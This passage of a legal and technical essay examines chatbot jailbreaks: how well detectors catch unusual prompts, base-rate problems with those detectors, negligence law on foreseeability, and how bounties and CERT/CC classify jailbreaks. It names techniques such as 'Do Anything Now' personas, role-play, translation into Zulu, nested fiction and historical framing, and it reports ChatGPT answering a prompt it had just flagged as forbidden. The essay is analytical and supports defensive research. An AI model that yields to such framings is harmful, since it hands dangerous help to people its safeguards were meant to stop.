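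Role-play is harder to call unusual. Pretraining text contains a lot of fiction, and people often ask chatbots for it. Impersonation and fictional scenarios made up 51 percent of the adversarial dialogues in the challenge described in *Guarding the Guardrails*. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) compared 2.2 million conversations and found that jailbreak attempts overlapped heavily with normal conversations on measures of complexity. The study identified attempts by how toxic the user's messages were, so it must have counted some plain requests as jailbreaks. Still, the overlap is hard to reconcile with the idea that jailbreak prompts stand out.

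In a long conversation, no single message need be odd. The probability of the whole is a product:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A filter that checks each message separately can miss one that is unusual only given the earlier messages. In *Automating Deception* (2025), attacks on OpenAI's GPT models succeeded more often with conversation history. But length alone is a poor warning sign. About 38,000 of the conversations collected by Zhao and colleagues went beyond 10 turns (only 3.7 percent of the total), and there is no reason to think that most of them were attacks.

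### Attackers do not draw at random

Inputs also change without anyone trying to defeat the model. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a negative word that people start using as slang for something good, which makes what a model learned about the word out of date. Models lose accuracy when such shifts occur, sometimes abruptly. But an attacker may well respond when the developer retrains the model, whereas slang does not change in response to retraining.

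Ordinary test accuracy assumes that the test prompts are random draws from some distribution. Let fail(x) be 1 if a prompt gets past the safeguards and 0 if it does not. A normal test estimates the average:

average failure = E[fail(x)], with x drawn from P

An attacker is interested in a different quantity:

worst case = max fail(x), over every x the attacker can write

The two can differ greatly. Suppose one rewording in 10,000 gets through. A developer who tests 1,000 random rewordings has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failures. An attacker who tries 10,000 has about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one, and can then reuse and share it. Attackers can also do better than chance by learning from each refusal. In FAR.AI's tests of Grok and Gemini, combinations of techniques chosen by experts worked far more often than random combinations.

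A low probability under P is therefore not very reassuring. It means that few users will send the prompt by accident, but it does not limit how often somebody will send it on purpose.

Ganguly and colleagues argue that attackers' prompts can be detected because they are "by definition" out-of-distribution, since they must depart from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses. That is true of gibberish and perhaps of encoded text, but a role-play prompt can be fluent English throughout. An attacker who knows about a filter for unusual prompts must find an x with fail(x) = 1 and P(x) ≥ τ. Testing is needed to establish whether such prompts exist, because the definition cannot.

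*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) treats robustness to new data and robustness to attackers as separate problems that need separate tests. A detector that works well on unfamiliar datasets may still fail against prompts designed to evade it. Fomin cites research by Nasr and colleagues in which such attacks got past twelve recent defences.

### A published jailbreak becomes ordinary traffic

Users copy jailbreaks from one another. *Do Anything Now* (2023) collected prompts from online communities and found that 1,405 of them, or 9.28 percent, were jailbreaks. Of the 7,308 accounts that shared prompts, 803 had created at least one jailbreak.

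In WildChat, Zhao and colleagues found that many of the jailbreak prompts were exact copies of prompts circulating online. The seven most prominent appeared 9,845 times in total. One of them, the persona prompt "Do Anything Now", appeared 2,337 times, from 531 users. The researchers counted a jailbreak as successful when an automatic tool marked the reply as toxic. By that measure, "Do Anything Now" worked in 15.8 percent of cases, and the most successful of the seven worked in 71.2 percent. Most of the toxic messages in WildChat were sexual, so these rates are weak evidence about weapons or hacking, but they do show that a prompt can be common among users and still work.

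Jailbreak attempts are not rare either. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, a 2025 survey, roughly a quarter of the chatbot users (168 men and 60 women) said they had tried one. Their motives included curiosity, entertainment and wanting information that the chatbot had refused to give.

Whether a prompt is out-of-distribution changes over time. On the day someone invents it, it may be unlike anything in the safety training or in normal traffic. A month later, thousands of people may have sent it, so it is no longer unusual in user traffic. It enters the safety training only when the developer adds it, and it may enter the next model's pretraining text if someone collects posts from the forum where it appeared. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a wider loop in which users adapt their prompts to a model's replies and developers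 then train the model on new data. Anyone who says a prompt was out-of-distribution should therefore give a date as well as a reference distribution.

Filters can adapt quickly to a new type of jailbreak once they have examples of it. Yang and colleagues built a filter that needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance on a new type, though it took longer for encoded text and translation into Zulu.

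### What the detection studies compared

If jailbreak prompts are unusual, a detector should be able to pick them out. Several detectors can, on the test data their designers chose, but how much this proves depends on what each study compared the jailbreak prompts against.

Yang and colleagues used natural-language requests of at most 100 characters, mostly in English, to match what Transurban's customers typically send. About 12,000 were unsafe and 7,000 were safe. A plainly worded harmful request therefore counted as *in*-distribution, and the detector was meant to flag requests in unfamiliar forms, whether or not they were harmful.

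It measures the Mahalanobis distance from a prompt to the average safe request and to the average unsafe one:

d(x) = √[(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)]

Here f(x) is the filter's internal representation of the prompt, μ is the average for one group, and Σ describes how much ordinary prompts vary in each direction. A difference from the average counts more in directions where ordinary prompts vary little. The detector flags the prompt if the smaller of the two distances exceeds 99 percent of those in the training data.

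The test set had 1,050 jailbreak prompts, made by rewording unsafe requests in ten ways, and 954 ordinary prompts, of which 640 were unsafe. The detector caught 95.5 percent of the jailbreaks, and 96.8 percent of its flags were correct. An alternative based on an energy score, which measures how confident the filter's outputs are, did worse. The researchers also used an energy score during training, along with 17,176 jailbreak prompts from another collection, to separate familiar prompts from unfamiliar ones. The detector had therefore been trained on many jailbreaks, and "unseen" here means that the test prompts themselves were new to it.

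The test included no harmless requests written in the ten unusual forms. A harmless question about a toll invoice, translated into Zulu, might well have looked as strange as a jailbreak prompt. Mistaking such questions for attacks may be acceptable for a toll-road chatbot in Australia, but a general chatbot with users in dozens of languages could not treat every unfamiliar form as an attack.

Ganguly and colleagues used a broader reference of about 40,000 curated safe prompts, with no harmful examples. They report that a detector trained only on safe English text worked about as well in more than 14 languages, which partly addresses the worry about Zulu. With the cut-off set to catch 95 percent of one set of offensive messages, the detector wrongly flagged 2 percent of safe prompts, compared with 75.2 percent for the best rival. However, much of this evidence concerns toxic or hateful text,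 and a detector that recognises insults may not recognise jailbreaks.

In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) tried to detect fluent jailbreaks by separating a prompt's goal from its framing. They trained a small network to do this inside a language model, using pairs of prompts that shared either a goal or a framing, but not both. Their detector compares a prompt's framing with those of about 1,200 harmless prompts and flags it if it lies beyond the 95th percentile. They tested two versions on eight models, and the one that did better on most of them was right 74 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the model. This suggests that a fluent jailbreak can still be unusual in some respect. But the researchers built their prompts from safety benchmarks, and GPT-4.1 wrote many of the variations, so a novelist's request for a convincing villain might not resemble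 the harmless prompts.

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, tested whether a classifier could catch types of jailbreak that were missing from its training data. They pooled public collections of jailbreak and ordinary prompts, sorted the jailbreaks by type, and removed one whole type from training at a time. The classifier caught 92 to 100 percent of the prompts in each of five held-out types. The rate was lowest for prompts that give the model a moral reason to break its rules, which the researchers consider the most distinctive of the five strategies.

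These results are encouraging, but the held-out types were not very different from the training data. Three of the five belong to one family, in which the prompt claims some special status or mode for the model, so similar prompts stayed in the training data. A classifier with just over 80 percent accuracy assigned many of the type labels, so some examples of a removed type may also have remained. The study covered only English and left out strings of random characters.

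Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, used a labelled set of jailbreak and ordinary prompts as their reference and found that the two groups separate clearly in the internal activity of eight models, often in early layers. The paper's headline figures come from a separate test, in which the researchers took a version of Llama without its safety training and skipped the layers where the jailbreak signal was strong. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, counting garbled output as a successful block, and left 94 of 100 harmless prompts with normal answers. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked used personas or role-play. The test jailbreaks came from the same collection as the training set.

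Fomin shows why the shared source is a problem. The study combined 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts, covering jailbreaks, prompt injections, plain harmful requests and harmless text, and trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity. It scored the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one. For one Llama model, the AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time for testing. Across four models, the AUC dropped by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

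A likely reason is that the classifier partly learns where a prompt came from. Another classifier in the study correctly identified a prompt's dataset 96.6 percent of the time. If all the harmless examples in one dataset are office emails, a detector can score well by learning that office emails are harmless. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar, smaller effect. Its detector lost 4 to 8 points on F1, a score that combines missed attacks and false alarms, when trained on one dataset and tested on others.

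The same doubt applies to Ganguly and colleagues, who took safe prompts from one pool and harmful ones from separate benchmarks. Their detector may have distinguished prompts by source as well as by intent. They also tested harmless prompts that look harmful, and report 75 percent fewer mistaken blocks than traditional methods, so differences in source cannot fully explain the detector's results.

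### Changing the reference changes the answer

Tehabsim and colleagues altered the reference on purpose and watched what happened. They distinguish two bodies of data that a detector may depend on. The reference data R affect the score s(x; R) that a prompt receives. The calibration data C are harmless prompts that fix the cut-off:

τ = the score that a fraction α of the prompts in C exceed

With α = 0.05, the detector should flag 5 percent of harmless prompts if real users' prompts resemble those in C. When the researchers calibrated MTK on 200 curated instructions and ran it on harmless prompts from real users, it flagged between 11.6 and 27.2 percent of them, depending on the model. The real users' prompts were out-of-distribution relative to the curated instructions.

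Recalibrating on real prompts brought false alarms back to about 5 percent, but on Llama-2 it lowered MTK's average detection rate over the twelve families from 96.5 to 57.0 percent. Small changes in the cut-off could also have a large effect on detection. For one family on that model, allowing false alarms to rise from 5.4 to 7.6 percent raised detection of the same prompts from 11.4 to 100 percent.

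In another experiment, they replaced 200 of the 800 malicious examples in MTK's reference with prompts resembling the jailbreak family it kept missing. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2 to 100 percent, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5 to 72.7 percent. On Mistral, the same change did not improve detection of the target family and cut detection of the others from 47.2 to 9.5 percent. Adding examples of a known jailbreak to a detector's reference therefore does not guarantee better protection overall.

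When false alarms were held to a stricter limit of 1 percent, none of the detectors that used internal activity caught more than 41.6 percent of jailbreaks on average. The attackers in this study only submitted published prompts and did not try to evade the detectors, so attackers who did try would probably succeed more often.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector that separates prompts well will raise mostly false alarms if jailbreaks are rare. Take an invented but plausible example, in which users send a million prompts and 1,000 of them are jailbreaks. The detector catches 88 percent of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 5 percent of everything else:

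- Jailbreaks flagged: 0.88 × 1,000 = 880
- Harmless prompts flagged: 0.05 × 999,000 = 49,950
- Share of flags that are right: 880 ÷ 50,830 = 1.7 percent

More than 98 percent of flagged prompts are harmless. For half of the flagged prompts to be jailbreaks, the detector would have to flag fewer than one harmless prompt in 1,000 while still catching 88 percent of jailbreaks.

Security engineers have long known about this. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, revisits a 2000 paper in which Stefan Axelsson argued that intrusion detection systems need very low false-alarm rates to be useful. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes the same argument about fraud. The share of alarms that are correct can vary more than tenfold depending on how rare attacks are, even though the detector's AUC stays the same.

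AdaptiveGuard's flags were right 96.8 percent of the time in a test where more than half the prompts were jailbreaks. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 3.5 percent of ordinary prompts. At that rate, if only one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, fewer than 3 percent of its flags would be right. The system also updates itself whenever it flags a prompt as unfamiliar. In the experiment, Yang and colleagues updated it only with jailbreaks that it had correctly identified. If jailbreaks were that rare in real use, someone would first have to separate them from a much larger number of harmless prompts.

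Nobody outside the companies knows the true rate of jailbreak attempts, and it surely differs between services. If one prompt in 100 were a jailbreak attempt, the detector in the invented example would be right about 15 percent of the time when it flagged a prompt. That is better, but most of the people it stopped would still have done nothing wrong. A court asking whether a detector would have made a product safer should consider its false alarms as well as its detection rate.

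A flagged prompt doesn't have to be refused, though. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* points out that the acceptable share of false alarms depends on how much trouble each one causes, and that a phone call to confirm a large transfer may be worth making even if most of these calls turn out to be unnecessary. A chatbot's developer can similarly send flagged prompts to a slower, more careful check. If that check kept 90 percent of the real jailbreaks in the example and cleared 99 percent of the harmless prompts, 792 jailbreaks and about 500 harmless prompts would remain flagged. This assumes that the second check doesn't make its mistakes on the same prompts as the first, but an attacker would look for prompts that get past both.

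## Can a developer foresee a jailbreak it has never seen?

A developer cannot list in advance the prompts that will get past its safeguards, because it would train the model to refuse any it could list. But it may have good reason to expect that some prompt will work, much as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Arguments about whether a jailbreak was foreseeable often confuse predicting a specific prompt with predicting that some prompt will work.

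### One attempt and ten thousand

Suppose that each new attempt at a jailbreak has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Anyone who sees a single prompt beforehand should bet that it will fail. But if people make 10,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.99995

or about 99.995 percent. On average, ten attempts would succeed. The developer can be almost sure that its safeguards will fail at some point without knowing which prompt will do it.

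Hurd and Moore (2002), in *Negligence in the Air*, describe someone who fires several stones from a slingshot towards a crowd. Each person runs only a small risk, but a stone will probably hit somebody. Hurd and Moore think it would be absurd to excuse the shooter on the ground that no particular person was in much danger.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but real jailbreak attempts are not, because many users copy the same prompts. If the 10,000 attempts consist of 100 different prompts, each sent 100 times with the same result, the chance of at least one success falls to 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 percent.

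The developer may also be unsure how good its safeguards are. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the safeguards would stop all of these attempts, and a 50 percent chance that 1 attempt in 500 would succeed. The average success rate is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance of at least one success is only about 50 percent.

Attackers also learn from refusals, while a developer who notices an attack can block the next one. So 99.995 percent is not an estimate for any real system. A developer would get a more realistic estimate by looking at what happened when skilled people attacked similar systems.

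### The type of harm and the manner in which it happens

In negligence cases, judges generally require that the defendant could have foreseen the type of harm, but the exact way it came about need not have been foreseeable. The usual starting point in English law is *The Wagon Mound* (1961). A ship leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil later caught fire and damaged a wharf. The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, ruled that the company operating the ship was not liable for the fire, because it could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water.

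In a second case about the same fire, the Privy Council heard different evidence and held the company liable. Hurd and Moore note that the judges considered how serious a fire would be and how easily the company could have removed the risk, as well as how likely the fire was.

The House of Lords case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) is closer to the problem of a new jailbreak. In November 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh took a tea break and left an open manhole under a canvas tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, went in to explore. A lamp fell into the hole, and some of its paraffin vaporised and exploded. The eight-year-old fell in and was badly burned.

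The experts agreed that nobody would have expected the explosion, and the Scottish courts rejected the boy's claim for that reason. The House of Lords unanimously disagreed, holding that the workmen should have foreseen that a child might break a lamp and suffer burns. Lord Guest reasoned that an explosion was one way a paraffin lamp could burn someone, and Lord Reid called the lamp "a known source of danger" that had behaved unpredictably. It made no difference that the burns were worse than anyone would have expected.

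A new jailbreak prompt is rather like the explosion. If a developer should have expected people to use its model to get instructions for making weapons, the surprising way the prompt worked is not much of a defence. But the boys were too young to blame, whereas someone who jailbreaks a model to hurt people has made a deliberate choice. Lord Reid also accepted that a new and unexpected factor could sometimes be the real cause of an accident. His example came from an earlier case in which hot tea from an urn had scalded some children. If the ceiling had fallen and upset the urn, the failure to move the children out of the way would not have caused their injuries.

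American courts use several tests that often lead to similar results. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes "Restatements" of the law, which courts can adopt. Section 29 of the third Restatement of Torts limits liability to "those harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious" (quoted in Reynolds and Scales, 2010, *New Duty and Causation Analysis*). Steenson (2023) explains that the key question is whether the harm was of the same general type as the harms that made the conduct wrongful.

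The Iowa Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009) and repeated the Restatement's example of a hunter who hands a loaded shotgun to a child. The child drops it and breaks a toe. Handing over the gun was careless because the child might shoot someone, so the hunter is not liable for the broken toe.

In the Iowa case, the owners of a trampoline had taken it apart and left the pieces about 38 feet from a road. A storm blew the top onto the road, and a driver swerved to avoid it and crashed. The court held that a jury could find this type of accident foreseeable. Justice Cady agreed that the case should go to trial, but pointed out that nobody had yet explained how the wind could have lifted the trampoline, and that a trampoline lying flat on the ground might be a different matter. By the same reasoning, someone suing over a jailbreak should try to show that the developer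 had reason to know about the kind of weakness the jailbreak exploited, and not only that jailbreaks exist.

### Many small risks and one precaution

Foreseeability also matters to an earlier question, whether the defendant was careless at all. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand proposed that it is negligent to leave out a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident and L is the loss it would cause. If P refers to a single jailbreak prompt, the developer will nearly always win, because the chance that someone will send that prompt and do harm with the answer is tiny.

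Hurd and Moore argue that a proper calculation must include every harm that the conduct risks. In simplified form, the test becomes

B < P₁L₁ + P₂L₂ + … + PₙLₙ

In an invented example, if each of a million possible prompts had a 1 in 100 million chance of leading to $10 million of damage, each would add only 10 cents to the expected loss, but together they would add $100,000. A single filter that stopped all of them would be worth having at any cost below $100,000, including the value of the useful answers it blocked by mistake. Unlike the chance of at least one success, the expected loss is the same whether or not the attempts are independent.

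### Who chooses how to describe the risk?

The type-of-harm rule works only if people can agree on how to classify a harm. *Foreseeability Conventions*, a law review article, quotes the legal scholar Clarence Morris, who argued that an accident will seem unforeseeable if a court adopts a detailed description of the facts and foreseeable if it adopts a general one.

In *Palsgraf*, a New York case from 1928, railway staff helped a passenger with a package onto a moving train. The package contained fireworks, which exploded and injured a woman many feet away on the platform. Hardly anyone would have predicted that sequence, but it was easy to predict that careless railway staff might injure someone on a platform. The judges disagreed about whether to describe the harm in specific or general terms, and the railway won.

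Jailbreaks raise the same difficulty. Suppose that someone writes a request in a new code, gets malicious software from a chatbot, and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. A lawyer could describe the risk as any of the following:

1. Someone might send that exact text.
2. Someone might use an unfamiliar code to get malicious software.
3. Someone might get past the safeguards and obtain help with a cyberattack.
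4. Someone might suffer harm because of a chatbot.

Nobody could have foreseen a jailbreak's exact text, while almost any injury is foreseeable if the risk is described as broadly as "harm because of a chatbot". A serious argument would be about something between these extremes, such as unfamiliar codes or cyberattacks, and by 2026 a developer would struggle to call either unforeseeable.

Hurd and Moore call this "the description problem" and think it defeats tests like the one in section 29. In one of their examples, a man carelessly winds someone else's antique clock too tightly. A passing driver sees this through the window, gets distracted, and hits the clock owner's car. The damage to the car is within the risk the man took if we describe that risk as "damage to the plaintiff's property", but not if we describe it as "damage to the clock". Both descriptions are accurate, so Hurd and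 Moore conclude that any choice between them is arbitrary.

*Foreseeability Conventions* accepts that the word "foreseeable" does not settle such cases, but argues that lawyers and judges have developed conventions that often do. In tort law, which covers negligence, courts by convention describe events fairly generally. They use more detail in contract cases, where they want to respect what the parties agreed, and in criminal cases, where they want to avoid excessive punishment.

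One New York prosecution followed the death of a worker who was cleaning an oil tank trailer when water from a high-pressure washer hit an unprotected light bulb and caused an explosion. The court found that the way the explosion happened was not foreseeable enough for criminal charges. According to the article, foreseeability would have been no great obstacle to a negligence claim. The same jailbreak could therefore be foreseeable in a civil suit but not in a prosecution.

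Each side's lawyers propose the description that suits them, and no one person has the final choice in advance. Under the approach the Iowa Supreme Court adopted, the jury normally decides what was foreseeable, unless no reasonable person could disagree. If a company asks the judge to end the case before trial, the judge must consider the whole range of harms that a jury could find made the company's conduct careless.

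In many jailbreak cases, a less arbitrary approach is to describe the risk broadly enough to cover the attacks that the missing precaution would have stopped, and no more broadly. If the complaint is that the developer did not filter answers about weapons, the relevant risk is that *some* prompt would produce such an answer, since the filter would have checked the answer regardless of the prompt. If the complaint is that the developer ignored one published prompt, the risk should be described more narrowly, and it matters when the developer learned of the prompt. This fits the idea behind section 29, that the reasons for calling someone careless should also set the limits of their liability. People could still disagree about how broadly to describe the harm.

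### What developers knew

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that insiders and outside experts would red-team their systems before release, including for misuse. A company that makes such a promise, or pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, must think that some attacks might work. But the promises are weak evidence of what a company knew about any particular vulnerability.

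Safety frameworks are more specific. They set out the severe risks a developer will test for and the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. Ramakrishnan (2026) notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that California now requires developers of the most advanced models to have such frameworks and to report incidents, and that New York has a similar law. If a developer's framework discusses biological weapons, the developer can hardly say later that it could not have foreseen anyone using the model to help make one. If the framework omits a risk, that is much weaker evidence that the developer could not have foreseen it, since the developer may have written the framework carelessly.

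The best evidence that safeguards will fail comes from government tests, above all those of the UK AI Security Institute, which found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested between November 2023 and December 2025. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* publicised the finding but also described "huge strides" in safeguards. The institute works with developers to improve their safeguards, so some developers presumably knew about these weaknesses before the public did.

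In July 2026, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two leading models. But it did not test adaptive attacks, so a developer could not safely conclude from the results that no jailbreak existed.

These tests also measure what experts can do. If a specialist needs several hours to get past a safeguard, the developer should expect some specialists to succeed but has less reason to expect ordinary users to. The developer should also expect a specialist to publish the prompt, which would make ordinary users more likely to succeed.

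A report from December 2025 cannot show what a company should have known when it released a model in 2023. But most developers run their models as online services and can add safeguards at any time. If a company kept offering an older model in 2026 without improving its safeguards, a court could reasonably ask what the company knew by then.

### The responsibility-gap argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody whom we can fairly hold responsible. The argument goes roughly as follows:

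1. People are responsible only for what they can control, so they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose what to do.
2. If an ordinary machine works as specified, its operator is responsible for the results, and if it has a flaw, the manufacturer is.
3. A learning machine acts on what it has learned, which its manufacturer and operator cannot fully predict.
4. It is therefore unjust to hold either of them responsible for what it does.

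In one example, an elevator that learns from traffic in a building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing the executive to miss an important meeting. In another, a robot pet discovers that galloping saves battery power and runs into a small child. Matthias thought that society would not give up such machines, so it would have to find a way to deal with the gap.

Applied to jailbreaks, the argument would be that the developer chose the training examples but did not write the model's replies. Nobody would be to blame for the reply to an unfamiliar prompt, because nobody can work it out by inspecting the model. One difficulty is that the user often meant to cause harm. The argument is stronger if the user was a child or rephrased a question innocently.

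Matthias was also especially concerned about machines that keep learning while in use. A chat model's weights normally stay the same between updates, so the developer can test the same model that the public will use. Matthias said that trained neural networks are "black boxes" even without further learning, and that people can find out what they will do only by trying test inputs, but developers can do this through red-teaming.

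A developer can be responsible for a model's action without having been able to predict it. The workmen in Edinburgh could not have predicted the explosion, but they could have left someone to guard the manhole. A developer likewise cannot predict each reply, but it can decide whether to release the model, which filters to use, and what to do when someone reports a jailbreak.

A developer that handles millions of prompts can take a statistical view of jailbreaks. *Foreseeability Conventions* describes how large-scale industry and insurance led courts to treat more accidents as foreseeable, because harms that seem like flukes one at a time become predictable in large numbers. Matthias rejected a statistical answer in a footnote, because even if 97 percent of elevators run within 1 percent of their best performance, this does not guarantee that a particular elevator will avoid errors. That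 is true, but negligence law requires reasonable precautions against risks rather than a guarantee, and statistics are often the best evidence of a risk.

In another footnote, Matthias allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive elevators without proper warnings. He set this aside as a different point, but it covers much of the complaint after a jailbreak. People usually object to the company's decision to offer the product with the safeguards and warnings it had, rather than to its failure to predict one reply.

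Matthias added that the manufacturer may have had no safer system to choose. If so, and if the developer took every reasonable precaution, perhaps nobody at the company deserves blame. The same can happen with machines that do not learn, and Matthias gave the example of a remotely controlled Mars vehicle lost in a sandstorm through nobody's fault. The developer could still be legally liable, since strict liability for a defective product does not depend on carelessness. California has also barred defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence, as Ramakrishnan notes, though this does not by itself settle whether a particular harm was foreseeable.

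### A new kind of harm

The responsibility-gap argument is more persuasive when both the prompt and the harm are new. A developer may know that safeguards fail without knowing what people will do with the answers. Government tests mostly help with known dangers, because testers must decide in advance which requests count as harmful. Ramakrishnan points out that the most advanced models are among the most general-purpose technologies ever made, so harm could arise in areas that nobody thought to test.

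Suppose a model has an ability that neither the developer nor any outside expert has noticed. Someone discovers it with a jailbreak prompt and causes a kind of damage no one had considered. The developer expected jailbreaks, but that would not make this damage foreseeable, so the rule in *The Wagon Mound* would favour the developer. The injured person could reply that reasonable testing would have revealed the ability. If so, ignorance would be a poor excuse, but even careful testing may miss some abilities.

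A careless developer may also escape liability if the harm is not the kind that the precaution was meant to prevent. In *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner broke a rule that required animals to travel in pens, and a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep overboard. Pens might have saved the sheep, but the plaintiff lost because the rule was meant to stop disease. Suppose that a developer carelessly fails to filter instructions for weapons, and a user obtains some with a jailbreak prompt and has a breakdown after reading them. The filter would have prevented this, but a court might decide that the breakdown was not the type of harm that made the filter necessary. Hurd and Moore object that such results let blameworthy people avoid paying for harm they caused.

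### Judging foresight after the event

After something goes wrong, people tend to think it was more predictable than it was. This mistake is easy to make with jailbreaks because anyone can read a successful prompt and see how it worked, while the thousands of similar prompts that failed attract no attention. To guard against hindsight, the Restatement tells judges and juries to assess the risk as it appeared at the time of the alleged carelessness. Hurd and Moore add that a lawsuit tends to focus on the one harm that happened and one precaution that might have prevented it, although the defendant had to consider many possible harms and precautions.

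Hindsight can also favour the developer. When a court reads the whole prompt with all its odd details, the incident can look like a freak accident, even if the developer had expected something like it for years. The best protection against both mistakes is to check first what types of harm people had written about before the incident, in sources such as red-teaming records, safety frameworks and government test results.

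But if such records can count against a developer, it has a reason not to create them. Ramakrishnan warns that liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, and wants the government or independent experts to have the power to check that developers investigate properly. Outside testing reduces this problem, because a developer that has received the results will know about a weakness even if it chose not to look for it.

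## Do developers and security bodies treat jailbreaks as faults?

When somebody reports a new jailbreak, the developer must decide which team should handle it, whether to pay the finder, and what would count as a repair. Outside security bodies must decide whether to publish a warning. Both usually make these decisions for practical reasons and before any lawsuit, so their records are useful evidence of what they thought a jailbreak was.

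### What the reward programmes pay for

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all exclude jailbreaks from their main public bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Anthropic's security policy of May 2026 limits rewards to flaws in the company's "infrastructure and code" and gives a separate email address for reporting jailbreaks. In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public bounty for safety problems that are not ordinary security flaws, but it also excluded jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). Google's bounty for AI products excludes them too, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

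Google explained that a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues", and pointed researchers to the reporting tools inside its products. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes OpenAI as calling such cases "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". This describes how hard the repair is without denying that something went wrong.

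Another reason may be that security teams traditionally protect one user from another. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot interferes only with their own conversation, and anyone who gets hurt is usually outside the computer system. Google's older criteria, which Dark Reading reproduced, excluded jailbreaks "in your own session" but accepted hidden prompt injections that change a victim's account. Microsoft's bounty for its Copilot assistant has similarly excluded prompt attacks with no security impact on anyone but the person typing. Google (2023) also excluded harmful uses of AI that were already possible with other tools. These are sensible ways to divide work among security staff, but they are little help in judging whether the product was safe enough for everybody else.

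The same companies pay well for some jailbreaks through private programmes. Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and defined a universal jailbreak as "a vulnerability". According to the forum post, the top reward was $15,000 in an August 2024 programme and $35,000 in a more recent one. In 2026, OpenAI raised its reward for a universal jailbreak on biological risks from $25,000 to $50,000. By comparison, OpenAI's bug bounty programme pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for an exceptional finding (Pogorelec, 2026).

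So these companies treat some jailbreaks as faults, depending on the subject and on how widely the jailbreak works. OpenAI pays $50,000 for one that reliably defeats its biological safeguards, but nothing for one that makes a chatbot rude. A jailbreak that helps with a single fraud probably earns nothing either, although OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The forum post argues for much broader rewards, covering nearly any vulnerability that could do substantial harm and that nobody could reasonably blame on simple user error.

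### Warnings from a security body

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which publishes warnings about software flaws and is sponsored by the US government's cybersecurity agency, has used the term "vulnerability" more freely. Its *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes a "jailbreak vulnerability" that involved setting the conversation in a historical period. When CERT/CC reproduced the jailbreak, ChatGPT several times in a row removed the prompt, displayed a notice that the prompt violated the usage policies, and then answered it anyway.

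Some part of the system had recognised the prompt as forbidden, so it is hard to blame the failure on an input too strange for the safeguards to recognise. CERT/CC recorded that OpenAI had mitigated the vulnerability. An OpenAI spokesperson thanked it for disclosing the findings and spoke of making the models "more robust against exploits, including jailbreaks".

Three months later, CERT/CC published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), which described one technique that used nested fiction and another that alternated between forbidden and ordinary requests. With almost identical wording, the first worked on eight companies' services and the second on seven, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok. CERT/CC considered each jailbreak low severity on its own, but thought that their success across services indicated "a systemic weakness" in popular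 AI systems.

CERT/CC notes are separate from the CVE list, the public catalogue that assigns numbers to known software flaws. CERT/CC's data record for the April note contains no CVE number or severity score. DeepSeek, one of the companies, objected to the security label. It called the first technique a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an architectural vulnerability, though it promised to keep improving the model's protection. CERT/CC named DeepSeek among the affected services but listed the company's status for that technique as "Not Affected", presumably because of this reply.

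### Why one flaw and one patch is a poor fit

With ordinary software, an engineer can often find the faulty code, correct it, and check that the old attack no longer works. The CVE system suits this kind of repair, because each number normally covers one flaw that an engineer can fix separately from other flaws.

Jailbreaks are much harder to count, because thousands of prompts may exploit one weakness and one prompt may work on eight companies' products. Anthropic's security bounty pays only once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. If the company applied that rule to jailbreaks, it might have to treat all prompts that exploit competing objectives as one flaw, which engineers could not fix by correcting a line of code.

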